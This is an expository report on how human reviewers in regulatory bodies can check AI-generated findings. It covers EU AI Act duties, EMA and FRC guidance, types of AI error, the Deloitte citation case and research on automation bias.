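Article 4 of the AI Act concerns AI literacy, which means the knowledge and skills to use AI sensibly and understand its risks. It covers "deployers", which include companies, public authorities and agencies that use AI under their own authority, according to the definitions in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A notified body that uses a document-analysis system and a medicines agency that uses a chatbot are both deployers.

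Until July 2026, deployers had to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) weakened this duty. Deployers must now take measures to "support the development" of AI literacy, but they need not guarantee "any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". The legislators explained that a strict duty did not suit every kind of organisation and burdened smaller companies in particular. The new wording also applies to a notified body whose staff use AI to assess pacemakers, although the legislators' reasoning better suits a small business that uses a chatbot to write advertisements.

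Articles 14 and 26 are more demanding. Article 14 requires providers to design an AI system so that the people who oversee it can understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret and disregard its output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Both articles apply only to "high-risk" systems. The 2026 amendments left the requirements unchanged but postponed them until December 2027 for some of these systems and August 2028 for others.

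A file-review tool probably isn't high-risk. The class consists mainly of two groups. One is AI that is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and needs an outside assessment. The other is AI for the uses listed in Annex III of the act, such as hiring, credit scoring and border control. A program that reads a heart valve's technical file is not a component of the valve, and Annex III does not list the assessment of companies' products.

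The legislators seem to take the same view. In the introduction to the 2026 amendments, they discuss bias in AI systems outside the high-risk class and give the example of "tools used to assess applications for various types of public permits or licences". An introductory passage can't settle how the law classifies a particular system, and a tool with another purpose could still be high-risk. But it would be hard to argue from this text that every AI system used in licensing is high-risk.

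An employer would probably have to follow the high-risk rules if it used AI to evaluate its reviewers' performance, because Annex III covers the monitoring of workers, but probably not if it gave those reviewers AI to evaluate heart valves.

Regulators and notified bodies can still use Articles 14 and 26 as a model. Article 26 requires authority and support as well as competence, so an employer that trained people but gave them no time to check anything would not comply. However, neither article contains a measure of success, and a reviewer can be aware of automation bias and still accept a wrong finding. For one use, the remote identification of people from biometric data, Article 14 generally requires two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. This is a stronger check, but it doesn't establish how well either person performs it.

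Article 31 sets requirements for notified bodies that assess high-risk AI systems, including some of the same organisations. The 2026 amendments left this article unchanged too. A notified body must have staff with knowledge and experience of the relevant types of AI, of data and of the act's technical requirements. It must also have enough in-house expertise to evaluate work that external parties do on its behalf.

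These requirements concern AI as the product under assessment. Someone who can judge whether a manufacturer trained its diagnostic software on suitable data may still not notice that an AI summary of a pacemaker file omits a test result. The requirement to be able to evaluate outsourced work would be a good model for AI output, but the article refers to external parties, and a notified body that runs software on its own computers could reasonably say that it has not outsourced anything.

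### Guidance for medicines assessors and financial auditors

Two regulators have issued guidance, which is not law, about people who read AI output. The first is the European Medicines Agency's *Guiding principles on the use of large language models in regulatory science* (2024), which addresses staff across the European medicines network. It advises them to avoid automation bias, to review all output for truth, reliability and fairness, and to examine it more closely when an error could do more harm. It also suggests that when they ask for a summary, they have the model quote exact sentences so that they can find these in the original.

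Another recommendation is to ask the model to confirm its own answer. This may catch a mistake, but the model can also repeat it. Exact quotations are better evidence, although, like Elsa's required citations, they don't reveal omissions.

The agency also warned that a model may lack the information to answer a question about a new active substance. This warning is less serious than it was in 2024, because a current model can read the application itself. It still matters for background knowledge, because the least has been published about the newest medicines, and assessors must rely most on their own expertise there. The agency asks users to keep educating themselves, but it sets no standard they must meet and leaves each authority to consider whether training should be mandatory.

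The UK's Financial Reporting Council (FRC) regulates the auditors of company accounts. In March 2026 it announced the first guidance by any audit regulator on generative and agentic AI, in *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026). The guidance doesn't transfer directly to a safety review, because auditors look for material errors in financial statements, usually by testing samples. Like a safety reviewer, though, an auditor is a qualified professional who relies on evidence that software has processed and is accountable for the conclusion.

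The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) comes closer than the other texts to naming the skill reviewers need. It calls for reviewers with "the appropriate competence to identify potential deficiencies in the outputs". Depending on the task, that may mean general audit knowledge, familiarity with the client or a specialist's expertise. The FRC also suggests that reviewers form an independent view of some or all of the output, for instance by making their own list of the risks in a company's accounts before comparing it with the AI's.

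The human role differs in two worked examples. In the first, AI summarises the minutes of board meetings, and the auditor must also read the minutes. In the second, AI scores contracts for the risk that a company has recorded revenue wrongly, and auditors test those that score above a threshold. The firm relies on earlier tests of the tool, which include contracts from different sectors and deliberately ambiguous cases, instead of checking every score. This resembles the NRC's three bins, because a contract scored too low may never get a close look.

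The FRC therefore describes in detail how to test the software but gives no equivalent test for the auditor. A firm that followed the guidance could know how often its tool misjudges an ambiguous contract without knowing how often its staff notice. The FRC does say that a firm may need to control a tool's use more tightly if reviewers may not reliably identify its errors. The obvious way to check is to give reviewers outputs that contain known errors and count how many they find, but the FRC doesn't ask firms to do this.

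In *How helpful is FRC’s guidance on generative and agentic AI?* (2026), an article by ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants, Daniel Clark complains that the guidance covers automation bias in a single paragraph on page 35. This is a little unfair, since the FRC mentions the bias on several other pages, though mostly in brief reminders. Clark is right that the guidance has far more detail on process than on how to challenge AI output that sounds confident. His colleague Ian Pay adds that smaller firms don't have the teams of technology and methodology specialists that the FRC seems to assume.

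Firms may not find out on their own how well the combination works. In 2025 the FRC reviewed six large audit firms and found that most had a process for approving automated tools but none monitored the tools' effect on audit quality, according to Board Agenda. The FRC has decided to carry out fewer formal inspections and rely more on firms' own quality management.

### What a qualification says about finding errors

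None of these laws, standards and guidelines requires a measured result showing that a reviewer can detect an AI's errors. The FRC names this ability but doesn't measure it. ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires effective evaluation of competence but lets the certification body decide what to evaluate. The mirror review measures only agreement with a colleague. By contrast, anyone seeking certification from a body that follows ISO/IEC 17024:2026 must pass an examination.

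Degrees and years of experience are only indirect evidence of competence, but an authority can verify them from a personnel file, they are hard to fake, and they exclude people who plainly lack the background. Someone who has tested pacemakers for two years has probably seen some fail, and may notice when a report leaves failures out. If AI-assisted review needs people who could do the task unaided, a degree and experience in the relevant field are sensible minimum requirements.

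These qualifications don't distinguish well between people who meet them. Two product reviewers can have the same degree and the same years in the same laboratory, while one opens every source and the other opens none. Experience from before AI was introduced doesn't show how a person behaves when given a finished draft. Experience with AI has the added problem of the five edited drafts. The personnel file doesn't include a catch rate for either kind of experience.

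Vollebregt points out that the European rules qualify people, not AI models. The rules also do not qualify the person and the software as a combination, although the two now produce the finding together. A reviewer whom a notified body authorised in 2022 doesn't automatically lose that authorisation when the employer introduces an AI assistant or when the vendor replaces the model behind it.

Vollebregt also expects notified bodies to validate their AI and to record which version they used. Both are worthwhile, but validation usually measures only how often the software is wrong. To estimate how many errors will end up in a certificate, a notified body also needs to know how many of the software's errors its reviewers catch.

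### The case for technology-neutral rules

There is a serious argument for leaving AI out of the qualification rules altogether, because a technology-neutral rule states what a reviewer must achieve and who is responsible, whichever tools they use. Mark Babington of the FRC made a similar point when the council published its guidance, saying that people remain accountable for the quality of an audit even as technology changes.

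The recent history of the AI Act supports this view. Legislators postponed the high-risk requirements largely because the technical standards were late, and they softened the literacy duty about eighteen months after it began to apply. A detailed rule on how to check a language model would probably become outdated even faster. If a 2024 regulation had required training in the typical errors of that year's models, reviewers would now be learning to look for some errors that have become rare. General clauses such as those in ISO/IEC 17021-1 avoid this problem because a certification body can revise its criteria whenever its tools change.

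Specific rules can also encourage empty compliance. A required AI course is easy to complete and audit, and an organisation might then treat the certificate as proof that its reviewers can find errors. The old rules at least focus on knowledge of the product, which reviewers need whatever tool they use.

However, being clearly responsible for a task doesn't guarantee the ability to do it. At the Lisbon conference, an audience member asked who would be liable if a manufacturer's AI put an error into the documents and the notified body missed it. Vollebregt answered that the person who decided what went into the submission was responsible, as had always been the case. This gives the manufacturer a good reason to be careful, but it doesn't help a reviewer at the notified body see the error.

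Existing rules also depend on how assessments are done. A rule that accepts five assessments as experience relies on the person who signs each assessment having done the analysis. If software takes over the analysis, five assessments become weaker evidence of competence, and a regulator who wants to preserve the original standard may have to change the rule.

A rule might require reviewers to find a stated share of the serious errors in a test file, whether those errors came from an AI, a junior colleague or the manufacturer. Because the rule would not name any technology, it would not become outdated when a new AI model appears, and it would measure the competence that a degree and years of experience are supposed to indicate. The regulator would have to decide which errors count as serious and what share is enough, and both may well differ between a pacemaker and a wheelchair.

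## How to check a machine-generated finding, and the skills it takes

To find a serious error, a reviewer has to know where errors can occur in a finding. A finding has four parts, even when they all appear in one sentence: a requirement, the evidence cited, an inference from that evidence about whether the requirement is met, and a stated or implied severity for any shortfall. Any of the four can be wrong while the others are right.

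An invented example shows how to check each part. A manufacturer sells a surgical instrument in a sealed pouch and claims it stays sterile for five years at 25 °C. Instead of waiting five years, the manufacturer ages packed instruments faster in an oven and then tests the seals. An AI system reads the file and drafts a finding: "The manufacturer has demonstrated the five-year shelf life. Samples passed all seal tests after 183 days at 55 °C (ageing report, page 14). No deficiency."

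### The requirement

The reviewer starts by reading the clause itself, in the edition that applies to this product, instead of the AI's paraphrase. Suppose the clause requires proof that the pouch keeps the instrument sterile for the whole shelf life under the storage conditions on the label. The draft doesn't mention storage conditions.

Small changes in wording can reverse a finding. *Reducing Detail Hallucinations in Long-Context Regulatory Understanding via Targeted Preference Optimization* (2026) lists five kinds of detail that language models get wrong in regulatory documents. These include thresholds, as when 70 megapascals becomes 75, and levels of obligation, as when "shall" becomes "should". In most standards "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation, so this change would wrongly pass a manufacturer who ignored a mandatory clause. Models also misstate a clause's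 scope or conditions, usually because they misinterpret how its parts relate. These errors are harder to spot than a wrong number and often more harmful.

Comparing the paraphrase with the original exposes all of these, but not an outdated edition, because the document is genuine and the words match. To catch that, the reviewer has to know, or look up, which edition applies.

### The evidence

Next, the reviewer opens the source and checks that it contains the statement. Sometimes this check is enough. The design document for the Idaho test facility limits containment leakage to 5,500 cubic centimetres per second, but the GPT-4o tool that Sinha Roy and colleagues tested gave the limit as 10,500, a figure that none of the source documents supported. Anyone could have corrected this by opening the design document, even without an engineering degree.

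A reviewer can check the source and still miss other misreadings. A Department of Energy spokesperson told the American Nuclear Society that Gordian, the Everstar tool that produced the department's 208-page licence document, did not always distinguish a parameter's safety limit from its operating range. The plant normally runs within the operating range and must not cross the safety limit. Gordian's compulsory citations don't prevent this error, because a draft can give the right number, unit and page and still misstate how much margin the reactor has.

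A finding may also cite a genuine passage that answers a different question. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (Suzuki, 2026) gives an example from public FDA documents on blood glucose meters. One assessment item requires a study to use at least two meters and take at least ten measurements per glucose level with each. Suzuki sent Claude Opus 5.5 the same request five times in one day. One answer was "Satisfied" and cited studies of the device's precision, which had used ten meters. Another was "Not satisfied" and cited studies of how blood composition and other substances affect the reading, which had used five meters with two repeats each. The other three were "Cannot determine". A reviewer who opened the document would find both sets of quotations in it, and would need to know which study the item is about to choose between them.

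### The inference

In the shelf-life example, the evidence is sound. Page 14 of the ageing report records 183 days at 55 °C, and every sample passed. The reviewer still has to judge whether 183 days in an oven can represent five years on a shelf.

A common rule of thumb assumes that the reactions that age a material double in speed with every 10 °C. The oven is 30 °C hotter than the storeroom, so the speed doubles three times, and the acceleration factor is 2³ = 8. Each day in the oven counts as eight days on the shelf:

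- 183 days × 8 = 1,464 days, or about four years
- five years = 1,826 days, and 1,826 ÷ 8 ≈ 228 days in the oven

The manufacturer stopped the test about 45 days too early. The citation is real and the quotation is exact, so checking the source won't reveal the problem. Only someone who knows how accelerated ageing works will see that the conclusion doesn't follow. A current language model would probably do the calculation correctly, but the reviewer has to know to ask for it.

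The error could easily come from the precedent of a similar product. If that product's label listed 20 °C, the factor would be about 11.3, and the same 183 days would support more than five and a half years. A reviewer with subject knowledge can also recognize when the rule of thumb itself fails, for instance because a plastic softens at 55 °C as it never would on a shelf.

Newer models make fewer crude mistakes, but their text still needs this kind of reading. Sinha Roy and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write one section of the safety chapter and gave it full marks on every measure. To illustrate its technical detail, they quote its description of the system that shuts the reactor down in an emergency. According to this description, the system uses "2-out-of-4" voting, meaning it acts when two of four channels agree, but the text then describes three channels. There may be a fourth elsewhere,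 or the design document may contain the same mismatch. The model also put "2-out-of-4" in curly brackets, which could mark a provisional value, much like the square brackets around the 55 psig in the Farley test. Sinha Roy and colleagues don't comment on the mismatch, but a reviewer should ask the designer which explanation is correct.

### The severity

"No deficiency" is the wrong verdict on the instrument. To choose between requesting more data and refusing, a reviewer has to understand both the possible harm and the remedy. If a seal fails in the fifth year, a surgeon may use a contaminated instrument, but the manufacturer can solve the problem by shortening the labelled shelf life to four years or by ageing samples for about another 45 days.

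Experienced people can misjudge severity even when they defined it beforehand. Eser, Gozin and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration Increases Efficiency in Regulatory Writing*, tested AutoIND, a tool that drafts parts of the application a company needs before it can try a new drug on people. The tool summarised the laboratory and animal research for two past applications from the drug company Takeda, which had 119 study reports in total. This took 3.7 hours for one application and 2.6 for the other, compared with an estimated 100 hours each by hand. An experienced regulatory writer then scored the drafts.

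The researchers defined a "critical regulatory error" as one likely to change how a regulator interprets a drug's safety, efficacy or compliance. Their two examples were wrongly attributing a NOAEL, the highest dose at which a study observes no harm, and leaving out the mandatory dose-formulation analysis, which checks that the animals received the intended dose. They reported no critical errors, but their detailed analysis found that the tool had assigned NOAELs to experiments done outside a living body and had left out the dose-formulation analysis every time.

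Perhaps the experts thought these faults would not have misled anyone. They said that no single error would necessarily have endangered acceptance, but that together the errors required an expert's intervention. They don't explain the discrepancy, though, and a manager who read only the summary would conclude that the drafts had no serious faults. The study also relied on a single assessor for its scores, and several authors work for the company that sells the tool.

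### What the AI left out

The checks so far start from the draft, so they don't show what it omits. To find omissions, the reviewer can list what a complete file on the requirement would contain, preferably before reading the draft, and then look for each item in the file. For the instrument, the list might include samples aged at room temperature, tests after rough transport, and every failure. If page 15 of the ageing report describes two seals that opened, which the laboratory excluded as handling errors, the draft could omit them and still match page 14.

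In Eser and colleagues' study, omissions were a much bigger problem than false statements. The drafts scored above 89% for correctness throughout, but the toxicology summaries scored only 32% and 59% for completeness. For emphasis, which measures whether important results stand out, they scored 6.7% and 37%. These percentages are points on a quality scale, not shares of correct sentences. The model, GPT-4 Turbo, is now old, but the kinds of omission are still instructive. Drafts left out the number of animals per group and the results of control groups, which a reader needs to tell whether a drug caused an effect. They were also three to five times as long as an expert's text, so a reader couldn't judge their completeness by their length.

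The comparison by Sinha Roy and colleagues suggests that omissions can persist even when a newer model gets the numbers right. GPT-5.2 gave the correct leak rate, unlike the older GPT-4o, but did not mention the reactor's emergency shutdown system, an omission a reviewer would not have noticed by checking each sentence in the output.

Sometimes the documents given to the AI are at fault. The Department of Energy's spokesperson said the Everstar document was incomplete because its sources were preliminary, and that this was "not a failure of the tool." That is fair, but the reviewer still has to ask for the missing information, whatever the cause. Gordian's own list of gaps is a useful start, but a reviewer who relies on it alone will miss whatever the tool missed. The expert who read the document called it consistent with a "Revision 0 document", meaning a first version, which is a more modest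 verdict than the "quality, rigor, and depth" in the Department of Energy's announcement.

### Six errors and four skills

The errors fall into six types. The table shows what each could look like in the shelf-life finding.

| Error | Example | What exposes it | Main skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented source | There is no ageing report | Trying to open the source | Tracing evidence |
| Real source misread | The report gives 138 days, not 183 | Reading the cited page | Tracing evidence |
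| Wrong edition of a standard | The AI applied a withdrawn packaging standard | Checking which edition applies | Subject knowledge |
| Faulty inference | 183 days at 55 °C count as five years | Redoing the calculation | Subject knowledge |
| Missing evidence | The draft ignores two failed seals | Comparing the file with an independent list | Subject knowledge, knowledge of the tool |
| Wrong severity | "No deficiency", though the label overstates the shelf life by a year | Working out what could happen to a patient | Subject knowledge |

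Tracing evidence means following a statement back to its source and comparing the two. It takes patience more than expertise, and an organisation can teach it fairly quickly. Subject knowledge takes years to acquire, but reviewers who have it catch more errors. It often helps them spot misread sources too, as with the safety limits and the glucose meters.

Knowing the tool helps the reviewer decide where to look. Suzuki repeatedly sent 70 requests to 14 commercial deployments, each a particular model reached through a particular provider. In 12 of the 14, the label changed for at least one request, for example from "Satisfied" to "Not satisfied". The cited evidence was usually even less stable. Claude Opus 5.5, reached through its maker's own service, changed its label on 11 of the 70 requests within a day but cited different passages on 23. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same labels all day but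 changed one or two the next day, so a one-day trial would have missed the change.

A reviewer can check whether a finding is stable by asking the AI the same question twice. If the answers differ, the finding needs a closer look, but agreement does little to show that it is correct. Suzuki built a system that returns identical output every time, which makes it easier to audit, but stresses that reproducible output can still be wrong.

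Intuitions about a tool can also mislead. *From Regulation to Implementation* (2026) tested language models on EU product rules, including those for batteries, and found that the models could meet the regulatory requirements and still produce technically invalid files. The format was valid in 98% of files produced with the most basic prompt, but in only 5% of those produced with the most context. Many users would expect extra context to help. Ordinary software can test a file's format, so reviewers can save their attention for the content.

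Reviewers who are aware of their own limits pass questions they can't answer to somebody who can. This awareness is missing from the table because it doesn't catch errors directly. An electrical engineer who has never worked with sterile packaging, for example, may read the shelf-life finding and see nothing wrong. Even without knowing the rule about 10 °C, the engineer needs to recognise that the conclusion depends on how materials age, and that this is a colleague's subject.

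### How people found the errors in Deloitte's review

A report by the consultancy Deloitte for the Australian government contained several of these errors, and public records show how people found them. In December 2024 the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte to examine the Targeted Compliance Framework, under which a computer system automatically penalises people on welfare. The work resembled a regulatory assessment, although no licence depended on the result, because the consultants had to compare the system with law and policy and report their findings to a public authority.

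In a letter to the Department of Finance, Deloitte (2025) explained that its team had used generative AI for two publishing tasks at the end of the project: completing and formatting citations, and shortening a summary of a court case. Both tasks changed the evidence that readers would rely on, even though they sound administrative. Everyone on the team had received training that included the importance of reviewing AI output against the sources. The team reviewed the output and corrected some errors but missed others.

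The client also had a chance to notice. On 1 July 2025, three days before the final report, an official sent Deloitte a list of twelve "formatting issues", according to documents released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025). Most were stray spaces in web addresses or misplaced page numbers, but three were links that led to a "page not found" error. In the message, the official treated these as layout problems too. A dead link may only mean that a website has moved, but it can also be the first sign that a source doesn't exist.

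The errors came to light in August, when a welfare academic contacted a journalist. The journalist's enquiry, which the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) also released, listed two books that the law professor Lisa Burton Crawford had never written. According to The Independent's *Deloitte to partially refund Australian government for report with apparent AI-generated errors*, Chris Rudge, who researches welfare law at Sydney University, knew "instantaneously" that something was wrong. Rudge had never heard of a book attributed to Crawford, and its title lay outside Crawford's field. Tracing the citation would also have shown that the book was invented, but Rudge's knowledge of the field gave a reason to check.

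Other errors involved real sources. The report cited an article by Terry Carney under the wrong title and used it to support a principle of software design. According to the enquiry, the article argues against excessive conditions on welfare. The report also quoted a federal judge from paragraphs 25 and 26 of a court order that has no such paragraphs, and its citation for the case was for an unrelated migration dispute. Rudge thought this worse than the invented books, because the report was in effect an audit of legal compliance and misstated the law to the government.

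Officials then checked the references line by line and marked each as "Accurate" or "Review required". They found a citation to the 2014 version of a risk management policy that the government had updated in 2022, and citations to sections of the Social Security Act that don't exist. People could just as easily have made some of these errors. In a small example of knowing one's limits, a checker who was "not 100% sure" of one source's year noted the doubt and marked the source for review.

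Even this check was inconsistent. Three footnotes in the report give the wrong number for the same ombudsman's report, but the officials flagged only two of them and marked the third "Accurate". Their list also has columns for the verdict, notes and a link, but none for whether the cited pages support the sentence in the report. A real source cited for something it doesn't say, like Carney's article, could pass such a check once somebody had corrected the title.

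Deloitte's chief risk officer directed a further review, and the firm issued a corrected report in September 2025. The page for the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) records another corrected version in February 2026, so reviewers who knew the report contained errors and were looking for them had apparently still left something to correct. Deloitte (2025) admitted in an apology to the department that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". It agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee but maintained that its findings and recommendations were unaffected. That may be true, since the known errors were in citations and a case summary, and Deloitte says it used AI for the code analysis with the department's consent. But readers who can't trust the references need another way to check whether the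 findings hold.

Something similar happened in Western Australia a year later, with a Deloitte report on merging three universities. *WA seeks Deloitte refund over flawed AI-aided report* (Stanciuc, 2026) recounts that a Reddit post first drew attention to invented references. Guardian Australia later found wrong totals in the appendix, including two costs that add up to A$659 million but appeared as A$399 million. It isn't clear whether AI had anything to do with the sums. Anyone could have caught the mistake by adding two numbers, but apparently nobody did until the references had made people distrust the report.

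In both cases, outsiders found the errors because the reports were public. Most of the files that notified bodies and medicines agencies assess are confidential. Outside academics won't see a pacemaker's technical file, for example, so if the reviewer misses a reference to an invented book, there may be nobody else who can catch it.

### How many errors to expect

A reviewer who uses a good current system will probably encounter smaller errors more often than invented sources. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) reports a blind expert check of 100 AI-generated claims about European heart guidelines, all of which an automated verifier had already accepted. Five were wrong, but none was an invention. Two gave a heart-rate threshold as 175 beats per minute instead of 170. Another upgraded a recommendation from Class IIa to the stronger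 Class I, which is much like changing "should" to "shall".

The weighted error rate across all 14,274 accepted claims is about 3.2%, with a plausible range of 0.7% to 6.7%. Regulatory files are longer and less uniform than guidelines, so the rate may not apply to them. The same kind of error will probably occur, though, because regulations also consist largely of thresholds, conditions and grades of obligation.

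The researchers also used a second AI model as a judge. Claims that it disputed were wrong 27.3% of the time, against 2.2% for the others, so the researchers suggest concentrating human review on the disputed ones. That is a sensible way to set priorities, but skipping the rest would be risky. If the sample consisted of just these two groups, the published rates imply that only about 4% of accepted claims were disputed, and that about two-thirds of the errors were among claims the second model did not dispute. These figures are rough because there were only five errors in total.

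How much a second model helps also depends on which model is used. An organisation that wants to keep confidential files on its own computers may choose a small one. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026) reports that two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, found only about 7% and 19% of the errors in a benchmark of financial documents. Larger current models would probably find many more.

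At an error rate of 3.2%, a reviewer reads about thirty correct claims for every wrong one, and the wrong one may differ from the guideline by five beats per minute.

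## Over-reliance on AI findings and ways to reduce it

After thirty correct claims in a row, most people will read the next one less carefully. Automation bias then leads reviewers to make two kinds of mistake: commission errors, where they accept a wrong output, and omission errors, where they miss a problem the AI didn't flag. Even reviewers who know the subject and can open every source can make both, because the AI's answer changes how they work.

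### How the AI's answer changes a review

In the sterile instrument example, a reviewer who opens the ageing report without a draft has to work out how long a shelf life 183 days in the oven can support, and gets about four years. A reviewer who has already read in the draft that the manufacturer demonstrated five years starts from that figure and checks whether anything contradicts it. Nothing on page 14 does, so this reviewer has no obvious reason to do the calculation. Psychologists call this influence of a first answer on later judgement anchoring.

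The draft also narrows the reviewer's search. Because it cites page 14, the reviewer reads only that far and misses the two failed seals on page 15. In *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, a conference paper on nuclear regulation, Stein (2026) calls this "hypothesis narrowing", meaning that people look less widely for other explanations once a system has framed the likely issue.

Reviewers can also rely too much on the absence of findings. If the tool lists three concerns about a file, the reviewer may treat everything else as cleared. But the tool may have raised no concern about a table because, like the tool in the Idaho study, it couldn't read tables.

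Reviewers trust an AI tool more with each correct output, and up to a point they should, since a tool that has been right 200 times deserves more trust than an unknown one. But reviewers learn only about the errors they catch. They remember a wrong finding they accepted as a correct one, so careless checking can produce a long record of apparent success. Stein uses the term "learned carelessness" for the habit of accepting outputs with little scrutiny because errors are rare.

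Lack of time makes over-reliance worse. If a careful check takes 15 minutes, 400 checks take 100 hours, and a manager who allows 60 hours has in effect decided that reviewers will skip or rush some checks. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites evidence from patent offices, where a promotion can reduce the hours an examiner has for each application. Examiners then search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid on average. Patent examination is unusually similar to regulatory assessment because in both, an official compares an application with legal requirements and has to look for evidence against it. The finding concerns time rather than AI, so a shorter schedule could weaken a review whatever tool the reviewer uses.

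Applicants can add to the pressure on reviewers by using AI themselves. The Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as the month before, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting.

### How a more accurate tool can leave more errors

The number of AI errors that survive a review depends on three quantities:

errors remaining = checks × AI error rate × (1 − catch rate)

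Naito uses the same expression for undetected errors. The table applies it to 400 checks, with invented rates.

| AI error rate | Catch rate | AI errors | Errors caught | Errors remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 20 | 18 | 2 |
| 1% | 40% | 4 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| 1% | 90% | 4 | 3.6 | 0.4 |

The first two rows compare a mediocre tool that reviewers check carefully with a much better one that they trust. The better tool makes a fifth as many errors, but reviewers miss 60% of them instead of 10%, so slightly more errors get through. Reviewers would have to catch at least half of the better tool's errors to match the result with the mediocre one. If they checked it as carefully as the mediocre tool (third row), only 0.4 errors would remain.

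An organisation that counts the errors its reviewers report would see the count fall from 18 to 1.6 and would probably conclude that the process had improved. Naito points out that institutions can respond only to the errors they catch.

The formula gives every error the same weight, although a wrong pressure limit is more serious than a wrong heading. It also leaves out the mistakes that reviewers would make without AI, so it can be used to compare two tools but not to show whether either is better than reviewing without AI.

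The best evidence on whether rarity could cut a catch rate from 90% to 40% comes from visual search, in which people look for a target such as a weapon in a bag or a tumour in an image. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which participants missed 7% of targets when 50% of the images contained one, 16% when 10% did and 30% when 1% did.

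Professionals at work show the same pattern. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of 14 radiologists over nine months. Cancer remained rare, at about 1% of cases, and the radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 images in a laboratory, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that had been missed in practice. The settings also differed in other ways. For example, the radiologists knew they were being tested in the laboratory, but this could explain the lower miss rate only if it made them more careful than they are with patients they believe are real.

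*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. It found that when targets are rare, people demand more evidence before they report one, but do not become reliably worse at telling a target from something harmless. A reviewer who hesitates over a figure of 55 psig might likewise let it pass because the tool's figures are nearly always right. The low-prevalence effect was not reliably smaller in professionals than in novices. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, so the average may be too high. The effect was stronger when participants learned after each image whether they had been right. Reviewers rarely get such feedback, so the rarity of errors may affect them less.

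The rarity of errors alone doesn't seem enough to explain the reversal in the table. At Wolfe and colleagues' miss rates, reviewers making 400 checks would miss 6.4 errors if the error rate were 10%, and 1.2 if it were 1%. They would miss nearly twice the share of errors in the second case, but there would be only a tenth as many errors. For a better tool to leave more errors, something else must also lower the catch rate, such as anchoring or a review schedule shortened because of the tool's accuracy. The miss rates also come from looking at pictures, and nobody knows how well they apply to a written safety evaluation.

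### What happens when the advice is wrong

Researchers measure anchoring by giving people wrong advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The radiologists rated each image on the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

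| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was correct | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists performed almost equally well when the AI's suggestions were correct, so a manager could not have predicted from those results how much the groups would differ when the suggestions were wrong. Even the very experienced radiologists chose the right category less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

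The figures probably overstate what would happen in practice. As *Augmentation or erosion?* points out, the AI was simulated, and few organisations would keep a tool that was wrong in 30% of cases. The figures also compare wrong suggestions with correct ones, so part of the gap comes from the help that correct suggestions gave.

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers each examined 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels), once with AI and once without. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers called 19 in 30 readings unremarkable without AI, but only 7 in 30 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. The groups were tiny, but the result suggests that experts can sometimes resist bad advice completely. This is perhaps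 easier with a false alarm, because it points to a specific spot that an expert can inspect.

Language models give advice in fluent prose, which is closer to what a regulatory reviewer sees. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in summer 2025. Forty-four physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. Half got unmodified recommendations. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. Assessors who didn't know which group a physician was in scored the reasoning at 84.9% in the first group and 73.3% in the second, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. About 70% of participants chose to consult the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers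 Clinicians Wrong*.

The scores cover all six cases, although only three contained errors. If the entire drop in scores came from those three, the drop in them was about twice the average across all six. The trial shows that wrong advice is worse than right advice, but because it had no group without AI, it can't show how much worse wrong advice is than no advice.

Members of the public can be even more trusting. Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave ran experiments that let participants consult ChatGPT while answering reasoning questions. Shaw told Knowledge at Wharton that those who consulted it adopted its answer more than 80% of the time even when the researchers had made it wrong. Access to the chatbot also raised people's confidence, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. These participants were not signing a certificate, so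 the percentage shouldn't be applied to reviewers. The increase in confidence is more worrying, because a reviewer who feels sure is unlikely to ask a colleague.

Regulatory reviewers have weeks rather than minutes, which should help them, but their files are much harder to check than a one-page case. The review article *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more to an algorithm when its output is harder to confirm independently.

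### Stein's account of nuclear safety review

Stein, of the Breakthrough Institute, asks how automation bias might appear in slow, document-heavy work such as regulatory assessment. Stein treats the bias as a human and organisational problem that persists even when the software is very accurate, and argues that whether the AI will make an error matters less to a regulator than whether anyone will catch it.

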